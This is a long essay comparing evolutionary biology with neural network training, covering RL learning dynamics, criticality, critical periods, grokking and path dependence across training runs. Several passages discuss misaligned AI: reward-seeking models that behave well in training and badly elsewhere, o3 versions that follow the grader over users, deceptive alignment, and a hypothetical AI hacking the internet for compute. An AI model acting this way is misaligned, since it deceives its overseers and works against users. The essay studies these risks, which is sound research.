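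Under this rule, a learner chooses strategy i with probability p_i and receives a reward r_i between 0 and 1. It then raises p_i by ηr_i(1 − p_i) and reduces the probabilities of the other strategies in proportion. Strategy i gains when the learner chooses it and loses when the learner chooses something else. On average, the two effects add up to

change in p_i = η p_i (r_i − average reward)

As η approaches zero, this becomes the replicator equation, with reward in place of fitness. Suppose a strategy appears in 10% of attempts and earns 0.8, while the others earn 0.4. The average reward is 0.44, so with η at 0.1 the strategy's share rises to 10.36%.

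A strategy that the learner never tries stays at zero, so this system meets the precondition that the circles violated. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) notes that Lotka-Volterra dynamics are a special case of the replicator equation for two strategies, given suitable fitness functions. If each strategy's reward is fixed, the best one available takes over, much as in competitive exclusion. Strategies can persist together if each one's reward falls as it becomes more common, which can happen when a model plays against copies of itself.

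Large models do not follow this rule exactly, because their strategies share parameters. Rewarding a strategy in one task can make it more common in others. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses this to ask when training will produce a reward-seeker, a model that habitually reasons about how to get a high reward and acts on that reasoning. Such a model may behave well in training and badly elsewhere. The alternative is a model that learns what works in each environment without thinking about reward at all. (An environment here is a type of task together with its scoring.)

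In the post's toy model, every attempt either includes reward-seeking reasoning or does not. With a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it starts with an advantage in skill and the rival approach does not improve too quickly. It can also win from behind if its own skill improves fast enough. With many environments, what the model learns in one partly carries over to the rest. If each environment passes on a tenth of its effect to every other, the total effect in each is 10.9 times as large with a hundred environments as with one. An approach that carries over well therefore gains more from added environments than one that works only locally. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to win, and the relation is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

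The post describes a model that "sort of looks like classic replicator dynamics" but adds learning and transfer, and it takes physics as its example of an exact science to imitate. It lists several unrealistic assumptions, including that getting better at a task without reward-seeking does not help the network do it with reward-seeking, and that the effects of different environments simply add up. A commenter pointed out that the model ignores how much training it takes to learn a skill. If reward-seeking depends on local skill in every environment, it might be easier for training to improve that skill directly. According to another comment, arithmetic also works across many environments, so training on varied tasks could favour general skills unrelated to seeking reward.

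Other work on RL makes related arguments, drawing on biology to varying degrees. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that widely applicable patterns of thought might spread because training reinforces them in more situations, and it uses the word "fitness" in its name for the models it warns about. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* emphasises that the starting mix of strategies matters because of "rich-get-richer" dynamics. This resembles the head start of the strongest circles, but the mechanism is closer to a population's because a common strategy gets more chances to earn rewards.

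Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for describing quantitatively which training pressures make a model's traits more or less common. The researchers checked it on several RL pipelines and models. They argue that identifying the pressures behind misaligned (unwanted) traits is crucial for addressing the root cause. "Trait" and "selection" are terms from evolutionary biology, and Price's covariance term addresses a similar question about populations. But the framework's stated purpose is to measure training pressures, which does not require models to resemble organisms.

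*Physics of RL* proposes a direct test of how the variety of training environments affects reward-seeking. Researchers would first train a language model so that reward-seeking reasoning was fairly common and useful, then run RL on either one environment or several. If the theory is right, reward-seeking should need a smaller initial boost to take over when there are several environments. Researchers could also measure, rather than assume, how well each skill carried over to environments left out of training.

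Existing comparisons of released models cannot replace this experiment. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of RL that the grader rewarded one thing while users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader more. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find it. This result shows that RL does not always have this effect, but o3 and Olmo 3 differ in too many ways to attribute the different results to variety in training.

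## Controlled experiments: critical states, critical periods and sudden change

Niches and competition concern the parts of a network, but researchers have also borrowed concepts that describe a whole network. Two of these, critical points and critical periods, are easy to confuse because their names are similar. A critical point is the boundary between two regimes of a system, such as order and chaos, where small causes can have effects at all scales. A critical period is a window early in development or training when a disturbance leaves lasting damage. A network could have either without the other. Some researchers also use "phase transition", a term from the physics of critical points, for a sudden jump in performance during training, which may involve neither.

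### The edge of chaos

Around 1990, the computer scientist Christopher Langton suggested that systems compute best at the boundary between order and chaos. Langton studied cellular automata, in which many cells update at once according to a fixed rule. In a simple automaton, each cell is 0 or 1, and the rule is a table that gives the cell's next value for every pattern of values in its neighbourhood. Langton's parameter λ is the fraction of table entries that are 1. When λ is close to 0, a typical automaton soon stops changing. As λ rises towards 1/2, automata tend to become periodic, then produce long-lived complex patterns, and finally look random. Computation requires storing information and passing it on, and Langton expected to find both near the boundary.

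*Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield, 1993) describes how the physicist Norman Packard then tested whether evolution finds this boundary. He used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly discards the worst candidates and replaces them with mutated and recombined versions of the others. The automata had to turn every cell in a row to whichever value, 0 or 1, was more common at the start. Each cell responded to itself and three neighbours on either side, so a rule had 2⁷ = 128 entries. After 100 generations, the rules had gathered around λ = 0.24 and λ = 0.83. These values were close to where Packard had placed the boundaries of chaos, about 0.25 and 0.80, so he concluded that evolution favours the edge of chaos.

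Mitchell and colleagues ran a similar experiment 30 times, but their rules clustered around λ values of 0.43 and 0.57, and none ended up near Packard's boundaries. They also had a mathematical reason to expect values near 1/2. The task treats 0s and 1s alike, but a rule with a low λ turns too many cells to 0, so it misjudges some rows that have slightly more 1s than 0s. A hand-designed rule that outperformed all the evolved ones has a λ of exactly 1/2.

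When the researchers switched off selection, the population still moved to the region around 1/2 within about ten generations. Most strings of 128 random digits have roughly equal numbers of 0s and 1s, so mutation and recombination push rules in that direction. As with the bias towards common RNA shapes, what variation produces most often can look like what selection prefers. Selection then moved the rules slightly away from 1/2, because good rules that specialised in spreading large blocks of 1s or of 0s were easier to find.

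Mitchell and colleagues never found out why Packard's result was different. They did not know all of Packard's settings, and adding a similar mechanism to keep the population diverse made little difference. Their failure to reproduce the result removes important evidence for the idea that evolution tends toward the edge of chaos, but it doesn't prove that the edge is useless for computation. λ predicts only average behaviour. The hand-designed rule, for example, does not behave chaotically, even though its λ is in the middle of the "chaotic" range.

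### How far a signal can travel

Ben Poole and colleagues found in 2016 that wide neural networks with random weights also have a boundary between order and chaos, and that its location can be calculated. In the ordered phase, any two inputs become more alike from layer to layer until they are indistinguishable, while in the chaotic phase even nearly identical inputs become very different. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) used this theory to predict how deep a network can be before training fails.

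The main quantity is

χ = σ² × average of φ′(z)²

Here σ² sets the variance of the random weights, z is the total input to a unit, and φ′(z) is the slope of the unit's response at that input. When two inputs are already similar, the remaining difference between them (1 minus their correlation) is multiplied by about χ in each layer. The network is ordered if χ is below 1, chaotic if it is above 1, and critical if it equals 1. In the ordered phase, the difference shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every ξ layers, where

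ξ = −1 / ln χ

The average squared gradient is also multiplied by χ at each layer during backpropagation. In the ordered phase the gradient vanishes towards the input, and in the chaotic phase it explodes.

Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on handwritten digits and small photographs, varying the variance of the initial weights. The networks could learn if they had no more than about 6ξ layers. If χ is 0.9, ξ is 9.5 and the limit is about 57 layers, where the difference between two inputs has shrunk to 1/400 of its original size. If χ is 0.99, the limit is about 600 layers. The same limit held for both datasets and for two training methods, although the researchers could not explain the factor of 6.

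The theory also predicted the effect of dropout, which randomly ignores some units during training. Dropout affects two identical inputs differently, so they drift apart even in a network that would otherwise be ordered. This eliminates the critical point, so arbitrarily deep networks can no longer be trained. In the experiments, ignoring 1% of the units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

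This theory is much better than Langton's λ because it makes a numerical prediction that experimenters can test by changing the starting weights. But it describes a network before training, and it predicts whether the network can learn, not how well it will generalise. The original calculation covers only fully connected networks whose units have a bounded response. Later researchers extended the approach to convolutional, recurrent and residual networks, according to *Deep Learning Theory Review* (2019).

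The theory takes little from biology. Its methods come from statistical physics, and *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) develops a more detailed comparison with physical systems in which activity can die out permanently. Engineers put a network at the critical point by choosing its starting weights, and the theory does not predict that evolution or training will move it there.

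### Brains, image models and language models

Many neuroscientists suspect that brains operate near a critical point. In 2003, John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz recorded bursts of activity, which they called neuronal avalanches, in slices of rat brain. *Subsampled Directed-Percolation Models Explain Scaling Relations Experimentally Observed in the Brain* recounts that the frequency of avalanches of size S was proportional to S^(−3/2), and that the data suggested the frequency of avalanches of duration T was proportional to T^(−2). An avalanche ten times as large was about 32 times as rare, regardless of the starting size. A critical branching process, in which each active neuron activates one other neuron on average, has the same exponents. Activity would soon die out if that average were lower, and could spread through the whole network if it were higher.

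Power laws like these are weak evidence, because other processes also produce them. Keith Hengen, a neuroscientist who supports the hypothesis, says in WashU's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019) that they "can pop out of random noise". A perhaps stronger test, according to *Disentangling the critical signatures of neural activity*, is whether the exponents are consistent with each other. If the exponents for size and duration are 3/2 and 2, the average size of an avalanche should grow as its duration to the power (2 − 1)/(3/2 − 1) = 2. The paper calls the hypothesis "still widely debated".

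Hesse and Gross's 2014 review, *Self-organized criticality as a fundamental property of neural systems*, reported that experimenters had found evidence for criticality in cell cultures, brain slices and anaesthetised animals, but that results for awake animals and humans were inconsistent. Researchers also disagree about which two phases a critical brain would lie between. *Modeling neuronal avalanches and long-range temporal correlations* addresses this question and studies a transition at which collective oscillations begin. Hengen and a colleague nevertheless argued in 2025 that criticality is the brain's optimal computational state, as WashU's *A unified theory of the mind* reports. The argument that artificial networks should be critical because brains are therefore rests on a disputed premise.

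In *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, Vock and Meisel (2025) looked for criticality in 80 trained image classifiers. They measured how quickly a small change to an image grows as it passes through a network. The growth rate is zero at the critical point and positive in the chaotic phase. All 80 networks were in the chaotic phase, and the more accurate ones tended to be closer to the critical point. Measures of criticality accounted for 32% to 50% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 7% to 20% for measures of size.

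Because all the networks were on the same side, this correlation might only mean that good classifiers are less sensitive to small changes in an image. Vock and Meisel also tested networks on both sides of the boundary. They trained these networks on handwritten digits, with an extra term in the loss that pushed the growth rate towards a chosen value. Accuracy was highest when the rate was close to zero.

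In their next experiment, reported in *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, Vock and Meisel (2026) borrowed a mechanism by which real neurons regulate their own activity. Units that responded weakly to a set of images strengthened their incoming connections, and units that responded strongly weakened theirs. This rule brought networks to the critical point from both sides. When combined with SGD, it kept the networks close to critical, but applying it more strongly made them less accurate. SGD alone moved the networks further into the chaotic phase and gave the highest accuracy. The rule does not take the task into account, and its updates often opposed those of SGD. Criticality alone therefore does not make a network accurate, and any benefit depends on how the network reaches the critical point.

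Claims about criticality in language models often concern temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. In *Critical Phase Transition in Large Language Models* (2024), Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima studied GPT-2, which repeats itself at low temperatures and writes nonsense at high ones. They reported a phase transition in between, where correlations between distant words fall off as a power law, as they do in human writing. *PLDR-LLMs Reason At Self-Organized Criticality* (2026) links reasoning in one family of language models to self-organized criticality, in which a system reaches its critical point without anyone tuning it.

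A branching structure is a simpler possible cause of power-law correlations in language, and it doesn't have to be tuned to a critical point. Suppose the words of a text are the tips of a branching tree, and each step along the branches multiplies the correlation by 0.7. Doubling the distance between two words typically adds two steps, one up and one down, so it multiplies the correlation by 0.49. The correlation therefore roughly halves with every doubling of distance, which is a power law. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) reports power laws like this in artificial languages. A model that learned the structure of such a language would reproduce its power laws, so finding them in its output wouldn't be enough to show that the model itself is critical.

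### Critical periods in kittens and networks

In the 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel discovered that temporarily closing one eye of a young kitten can permanently damage its vision in that eye. Humans have similar critical periods. A child with a cataract may never see well with the affected eye, even if surgeons later remove the cataract.

Achille, Rovere and Soatto looked for the same effect in an image classifier in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017). They blurred its training photographs by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. They trained the network on the blurred images for varying numbers of epochs (passes through the training data), then on sharp images for another 160. If the blur lasted longer than 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times the normal level.

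The harm also depended on timing. A 40-epoch blur did the most harm around epoch 30, when a network normally improves fastest, and little or none late in training. The curve of harm against timing resembles one for kittens that had an eye closed for 10 to 12 days at different ages. But the researchers rescaled the axes to compare the two curves, so only their shapes are similar.

Other disturbances also had effects like those in animals. Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels did no lasting harm, and adult humans can likewise adapt to glasses that invert their view. Replacing the images with random noise did less damage than blurring them, because noise contains nothing to learn, while blurred images train a network to ignore fine detail. Animals that grow up in the dark similarly have a longer critical period and suffer less lasting damage than those that grow up in the light.

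Closing one of a kitten's eyes does more harm than closing both, which suggests that the eyes compete. Achille and colleagues' experiment had no such competition because the network had only one source of input, which they blurred. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) is closer to the kitten experiments because it fed the left and right parts of each image into separate pathways. The longer the researchers blurred the input early in training, the worse the network eventually performed.

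*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) explains this competition mathematically. The units of a linear network only add up weighted inputs, which makes its learning easy to analyse. When the researchers temporarily blocked one of two pathways at the start of training, the other learned every feature. A block in the middle of training affected only the features that the network had not yet learned, and a late block had almost no effect.

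A small example shows why depth matters. Two pathways must together produce an output of 1. Each has two layers with equal weights, so its contribution is the square of its weight. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight in the same pathway, so a strong pathway grows faster than a weak one, and the ratio between them stays the same. Both weights start at 0.01, and we block pathway B until A's weight reaches 0.1. A then contributes only 1% of the required output, but its weight will stay ten times as large as B's, so it will end up contributing 99%. If each pathway had a single layer, both would grow by the same amount after the block, and the same head start would leave A contributing just over 50%. Blocking B after training has finished changes nothing, because no error remains to drive learning.

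The model also reproduced a more specific biological result. In 1972, Ray Guillery damaged part of the retina in an animal's open eye while its other eye was closed. The closed eye later learned to use only the information that the damaged area no longer supplied. In the model, Kleinman and colleagues permanently removed one feature from the unblocked pathway, and the blocked pathway later learned only that feature.

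In both pathway experiments with linear networks, the final output was correct, so the early block changed only which pathway produced it. To study lasting errors, the researchers first trained networks on a more complicated table, then trained them to fill in the missing entries of a 100 × 100 table. Long training on the first table hurt deeper networks more and didn't affect a single-layer network. The damage disappeared when the networks were trained on 3,000 or 4,000 of the second table's 10,000 entries instead of 2,000. Plenty of later data may therefore prevent a critical period.

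### Do the causes match?

Biologists usually explain critical periods by biochemical changes that make the brain less plastic with age. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) contrasts two explanations for the critical period in language. Genes may program the loss of plasticity, or learning a language may itself cause it. Neural networks have no genetic program, so their critical periods show that learning alone can cause one.

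These experiments do not show that learning is the only cause of critical periods in animals. Michela Fagiolini and Takao Hensch found in 2000 that drugs which strengthen inhibition between neurons can start the critical period early in mice. Standard network training has no equivalent of these drugs. A network's critical period ends because the network has learned something, while an animal's also depends on a chemical switch. Achille and colleagues write that they do not mean to suggest that networks are necessarily a valid model of the brain.

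Networks can still help separate explanations that are hard to separate in people. Children adopted from abroad keep traces of their birth language even when they can no longer speak or understand it. To study why, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another. When later retrained on the first language, the models learned it 14% faster than models that had never encountered it. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers with those of a model without this early exposure. They conclude that the first language had become entrenched in the earliest layers, and that experience plays a central role in critical periods.

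Early blur may also help. Human infants begin with poor eyesight, and *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) argues that training a network on blurred images, then on gradually sharper ones, may help it learn robust features. This need not contradict the earlier experiments, which measured the harm from a blur that stayed constant and ended abruptly. Whether early deprivation does harm seems to depend on the order and duration of the training data.

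The critical period is a better example of borrowing from biology than the critical brain. Researchers used the kitten experiments to decide what to try on networks, and several interventions had similar effects in both. In both kittens and networks, pathways compete, an early advantage grows, and a late disturbance arrives after learning has finished. The similarity does not extend to the biochemistry that opens and closes the period in animals.

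### Sudden change

In 1972, the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed that species evolve in bursts, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. Neural networks can also change suddenly during training. The best-known example is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and learns to generalise only much later. Alethea Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in networks trained on small arithmetic tasks. One network fitted its training data in under 1,000 steps but needed nearly a million to do equally well on new examples.

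The sudden jump in performance hides gradual changes inside the network. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a network that had grokked modular addition, the task in which circular arrangements of numbers compete. The circuit that generalises grew steadily while the network still performed poorly on new examples. Performance on these examples improved abruptly when weight decay removed what the network had memorised.

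Some jumps may come from the way researchers measure performance. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues this about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If accuracy per token rises from 80% to 90% and then to 99%, the share of correct answers rises from 11% to 35% and then to 90%. The paper found that several apparent jumps became smooth when performance was scored with a measure that gives partial credit. Grokking is harder to explain this way, because the loss on new examples also falls abruptly, and loss has no threshold for a correct answer.

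In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on a grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner. At first the mouse moved up or left at random. Later it headed for the top-left region and took the cheese if it could on the way, and finally it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Regret, the gap between the reward the network earned and the best possible reward, fell sharply between these stages. They calculated regret exactly and with no pass mark, so the argument about metrics does not explain these drops.

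They had predicted the steps from a theory of an idealised Bayesian learner, which prefers strategies with a low value of

n × regret + complexity × ln n

Here n is the number of attempts the learner has seen. A strategy is simple in this sense if many nearby parameter settings perform almost as well. If a complex strategy has 0.1 less regret than a simple one but 10 more units of complexity, the learner selects the simple strategy until n reaches about 650, then switches to the complex one. In the experiment, estimated complexity rose as regret fell, as the theory predicts. It is still a conjecture that SGD behaves like this idealised learner.

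The linear networks of Kleinman and colleagues also learn in steps, but for a simpler reason. In a two-layer pathway with a target of 1, the contribution K grows at a rate of 2K(1 − K). K takes about as long to grow from 0.0001 to 0.1 as from 0.1 to 0.99. The network seems stuck on a plateau at first, although K is growing exponentially. Stronger features grow faster, so a network with several features learns them one after another.

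The share of a bacterial population that carries a beneficial mutation grows along the same S-shaped curve as K. Evolving populations can also change in similar steps. Elena, Cooper and Lenski reported in 1996 that cell size in a laboratory population of *E. coli* increased in bursts over 3,000 generations. Fitness in the cellular automata of Mitchell and colleagues also jumped each time the genetic algorithm found a new strategy. But these populations had to wait for a useful variant to appear, whereas K is present in the network from the start. A larger population or a higher mutation rate would shorten the wait for a mutation, while larger starting weights would shorten the network's plateau.

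Punctuated equilibrium in fossils is an even poorer match. Eldredge and Gould thought that most change happens when a small, isolated population splits off and becomes a new species. The new species then spreads, and its sudden appearance in the rocks may represent thousands of years of ordinary evolution. A training run has no population to split and no gaps in its record. The theory also gives no reason to expect weight decay to affect when a network generalises, so it is a loose metaphor for grokking.

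## Controlled experiments: path dependence and repeated training runs

Gould also asked whether life would turn out the same way if it could start again from some point in the distant past. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he described fossils about 500 million years old whose body plans vary far more than those of living animals. Most of those body plans disappeared, and Gould thought that "replaying life's tape" would produce a very different living world. In his view, the outcome of evolution is path-dependent, meaning it depends on accidents of starting point or order and not only on the environment.

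The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who helped re-examine the same fossils, disagrees, because separate lineages keep evolving similar solutions. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, points out that flight evolved at least twice among the theropod dinosaurs. Some Triassic reptiles from another branch looked so much like dinosaurs that palaeontologists misidentified them.

### A replay in bacteria

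In 1988, Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single clone. His laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh broth every day and freezes a sample every 500 generations. All 12 populations became fitter, evolved larger cells and lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose. At least three genes have mutated in all of them, although the exact mutations usually differ.

The broth contains a lot of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. Only one population evolved the ability to do so, by generation 31,500. None had done so for more than 30,000 generations, although billions of mutations had occurred in each.

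*The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) considers two explanations for how bacteria evolved to use citrate. Citrate use might need one extremely rare mutation, which would be equally unlikely at any time. Or earlier mutations might have made citrate use more likely to evolve, in which case later bacteria should evolve it more readily than their ancestors. Blount, Borland and Lenski tested these explanations in 2008 by reviving frozen bacteria from different generations and letting them evolve again.

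| Experiment | Replays | Replays that evolved citrate use | Source of the successful bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily transfers for about 3,700 generations | 72 | 4 | Generations 30,500 to 32,500 |
| Growth on citrate plates for 59 days | 340 | 5 | Generations 32,000 and 32,500 |
| Larger plate experiment, 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | Generations 20,000 to 32,000 |

Bacteria from before generation 20,000 never evolved the ability to use citrate. The third experiment alone was inconclusive (p = 0.08), but the three together gave strong evidence that this ability depended on earlier mutations (p < 0.0001). These mutations made citrate use possible, but it was still rare. In the largest experiment, only 8 of the 2,000 cultures from generation 20,000 or later evolved it.

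Conway Morris accepts this result but considers it "of only parochial relevance" because most other microbes can use citrate, and wild *E. coli* sometimes acquire the ability on plasmids, small pieces of DNA that pass between bacteria. This is a fair point about microbes in general, but it doesn't help predict what a particular population will do. After 30 years, still only one of the 12 populations could use citrate (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*).

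*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews many kinds of replay studies. In WashU's *Replaying the tape of life*, Losos says that convergence and its absence are both common, and that the useful question is "Why does convergence occur sometimes and not others?"

### Same score, different rule

Replays with bacteria are slow, and nobody can control which mutations occur. Neural networks allow a cleaner test. A random seed determines the random choices in a training run, mainly the starting parameters and the order of the data, so researchers can change the seed and keep everything else the same. They can also save a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters partway through training, and continue training from it several times.

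In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer, which gives the answer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples of the same kind. On average, two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of these examples.

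The researchers then tested the models on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it contains the same words, but "the nurse thanked the pilot" does not imply "the pilot thanked the nurse". On pairs like these, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Models that were nearly identical by the usual measure had learned different rules, probably because the training examples did little to favour one rule over the other. The models differed mostly on one of the six main categories of test sentences and were reasonably consistent on the other five.

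Differences in score between seeds can also be luck, because two equally good models will get different scores on a small test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. For the smaller model, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation from real differences between runs was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Real differences account for about 7% of the variance in the smaller model and 86% in the larger one. Luck of this kind can't explain a range from 0% to 66%.

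### When a run commits to an outcome

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used branching to find out when the outcome of training is settled. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies and finished training each copy with the data in a different random order. They then measured the error of networks whose parameters lie on the straight line between those of the two trained copies, such as the network made by averaging each parameter. If the error stays low along the line, both copies ended up in the same low region of the loss landscape, and if it rises, a ridge separates them.

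When the copies separated at the very start, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest. This rise disappeared when the copies separated later, after 1.5% to 3% of training for networks for small photographs and 16% to 20% for networks for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Because copies that separate later have less time to drift apart, the researchers also gave every copy of two of the networks a full-length training run after the split, and the result was the same.

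From then on, averaging the copies' parameters gives another good network. *Model Merging* (2026), a work on combining trained networks, includes this result among its foundations. The test is less informative about behaviour, because curved paths of low loss often connect even separately trained networks. Higher loss along the straight line between two networks therefore does not prove that they work differently.

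A ridge in the loss landscape sometimes coincides with a difference in behaviour. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes how Juneja and colleagues analysed McCoy's 100 models and found that those that used grammar and those that used the shortcut lay in separate regions of the landscape.

The bacterial replays and the branching experiments both found a point after which history matters. Bacteria with the preparatory mutations still rarely evolved citrate use, whereas copies of a network that separated after that point reliably reached the same region. The part of training before that point also resembles a critical period, except that the networks end up about equally accurate whichever region they reach.

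### Seeds in larger models

McCoy's models all started from the same pretrained BERT. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied pretraining itself in *PolyPythias*, comparing 50 runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed changed both the starting parameters and the composition of the training batches.

Average accuracy and the timing of the main stages of learning were very similar across seeds, and the models encoded grammatical information in similar ways. Their answers to individual questions varied more. Agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At that level, two models would choose the same answer to a question with four equally popular options about 62% of the time.

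Two of the 410-million-parameter runs had sudden jumps in loss and drops in accuracy. Statistics of their parameters became unusual long before their scores fell. Even so, van der Wal and colleagues could not reliably predict a run's final performance from these statistics until at least 120,000 of its 143,000 training steps had passed.

Larger models may depend less on their seeds. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes work by Fehlauer and colleagues on the same set of models. During training, the predictions of models with different seeds converge, diverge, and then slowly converge again. The second convergence is stronger in larger models. Trott found the same pattern in the models' preferences between phrases such as "gave him the ball" and "gave the ball to him". A possible explanation is that all the models first learn simple word frequencies, then generalise in different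 ways, and the larger ones eventually learn the same generalisations.

All these models are tiny by current standards, and repeating a large pretraining run is expensive. The largest models in van der Wal and colleagues' list of repeated runs are ten 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, whose checkpoints are not public. We can therefore only guess whether the trend holds for today's largest models.

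### Do networks converge on the same representations?

A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers that the input produces inside it. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that the representations of different networks are becoming more alike, even when one network models images and the other models text. They propose that networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. This is close to Conway Morris's view of evolution, because it implies that there is one world and only a few good ways to represent it.

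*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that Huh and colleagues measure the similarity of two models by checking whether they place the same items close together. For example, one could find a photograph's ten nearest neighbours in an image model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. If three of the ten match, the overlap is 0.3. Huh and colleagues report that vision and language models agree more as they get larger.

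Critics question both the measurement and its interpretation. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the link between performance and similarity appears only when researchers measure similarity by the overlap of nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues (2026) also challenge the hypothesis on technical grounds in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes their work to imply that some of the apparent agreement may come from a growing number of possible chance correlations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects a Platonic target. The "reality" in the hypothesis is a probability distribution over events, which is not a representation, so it is unclear how representations could converge to it.

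Networks may also agree because they have similar designs and learn from similar data. Blount similarly argues that repeated outcomes in evolution are evidence that history matters if shared history had already narrowed the options. Similar representations also would not guarantee similar behaviour. McCoy's 100 models began with identical pretrained representations and still learned different rules.

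### Why this matters for a model's goals

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) describes two extremes of path dependence. When it is high, the circuits that form early differ between runs, survive to the end of training and shape what the model learns later. When it is low, training replaces early circuits and reaches much the same result whatever order the model learns things in.

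One of their examples is an AI that learns to automate a factory and eventually becomes able to hack the internet for more computing power. Suppose its developers can check its goals only while it is fairly weak. If path dependence is high, the result of that check will probably still hold later, and an early correction should last. But another company with a slightly different training procedure might get a model with different goals. If path dependence is low, the two companies should get similar models, but the early check could be worthless. Researchers would instead have to predict the model's goals from general tendencies of training, such as a bias towards simplicity.

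Hubinger applies the distinction to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because doing so serves some other goal. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* analyses high and low path dependence separately because researchers don't know enough about what training favours. Hubinger concludes that deception is a danger in both cases. Low path dependence would therefore not be reassuring if every run tended towards the same bad outcome.

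Consistency between runs differs from consistency over time within a run, and Hebbar and Hubinger leave open how the two are related. The small transformer that Singh and colleagues studied first used in-context learning and later replaced it, so an early check of its strategy would have been misleading. McCoy's experiment, by contrast, shows inconsistency between runs.

In the comments on the post, one reader doubted that a single answer applies to all of machine learning and suggested that developers could choose a training process partly for its path dependence. The reader also pointed out that low path dependence is very hard to prove, because two models would have to behave alike on practically every input. McCoy's models would have seemed alike if the researchers had tested them only on ordinary examples. Another reader offered evidence for low path dependence, noting that induction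 heads, circuits that continue repeated patterns, appear at around the same point in training across many model sizes.

### Small differences that grow during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adds a source of path dependence that ordinary pretraining lacks, because the model learns from its own attempts. Geodesic built a toy model of this effect in 2026. The learner chooses among three actions, two of which earn the same high reward while the third earns less. Each action has a score s_i, and its probability p_i is proportional to e^(s_i). On average, an update changes the score by

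change in s_i = η p_i (r_i − average reward)

The two good actions are equally far above the average reward, but the more common one gets the larger update, so its lead grows. Suppose the good actions earn 1 and start with probabilities of 20% and 10%, while the bad action earns 0 and starts at 70%. With very small steps, by the time the bad action has fallen to 1%, the good actions are at about 92% and 7%, and the ratio between them has grown from 2:1 to about 14:1.

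Natural selection doesn't amplify a head start in this way. In the replicator equation, variants with equal fitness keep the same ratio, so the good actions would end at 66% and 33%. The right-hand side looks the same here, but it gives the change in an action's score instead of its share. Converting this to a change in share means multiplying by the action's probability again, which gives common actions an extra advantage.

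Real RL uses a limited number of attempts for each update, so chance can create the head start. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that began with the two good actions equally likely ended up with different mixtures of them. The runs varied more with small samples and high learning rates. Genetic drift also changes how common variants are by chance, but under drift, one gain does not make another more likely.

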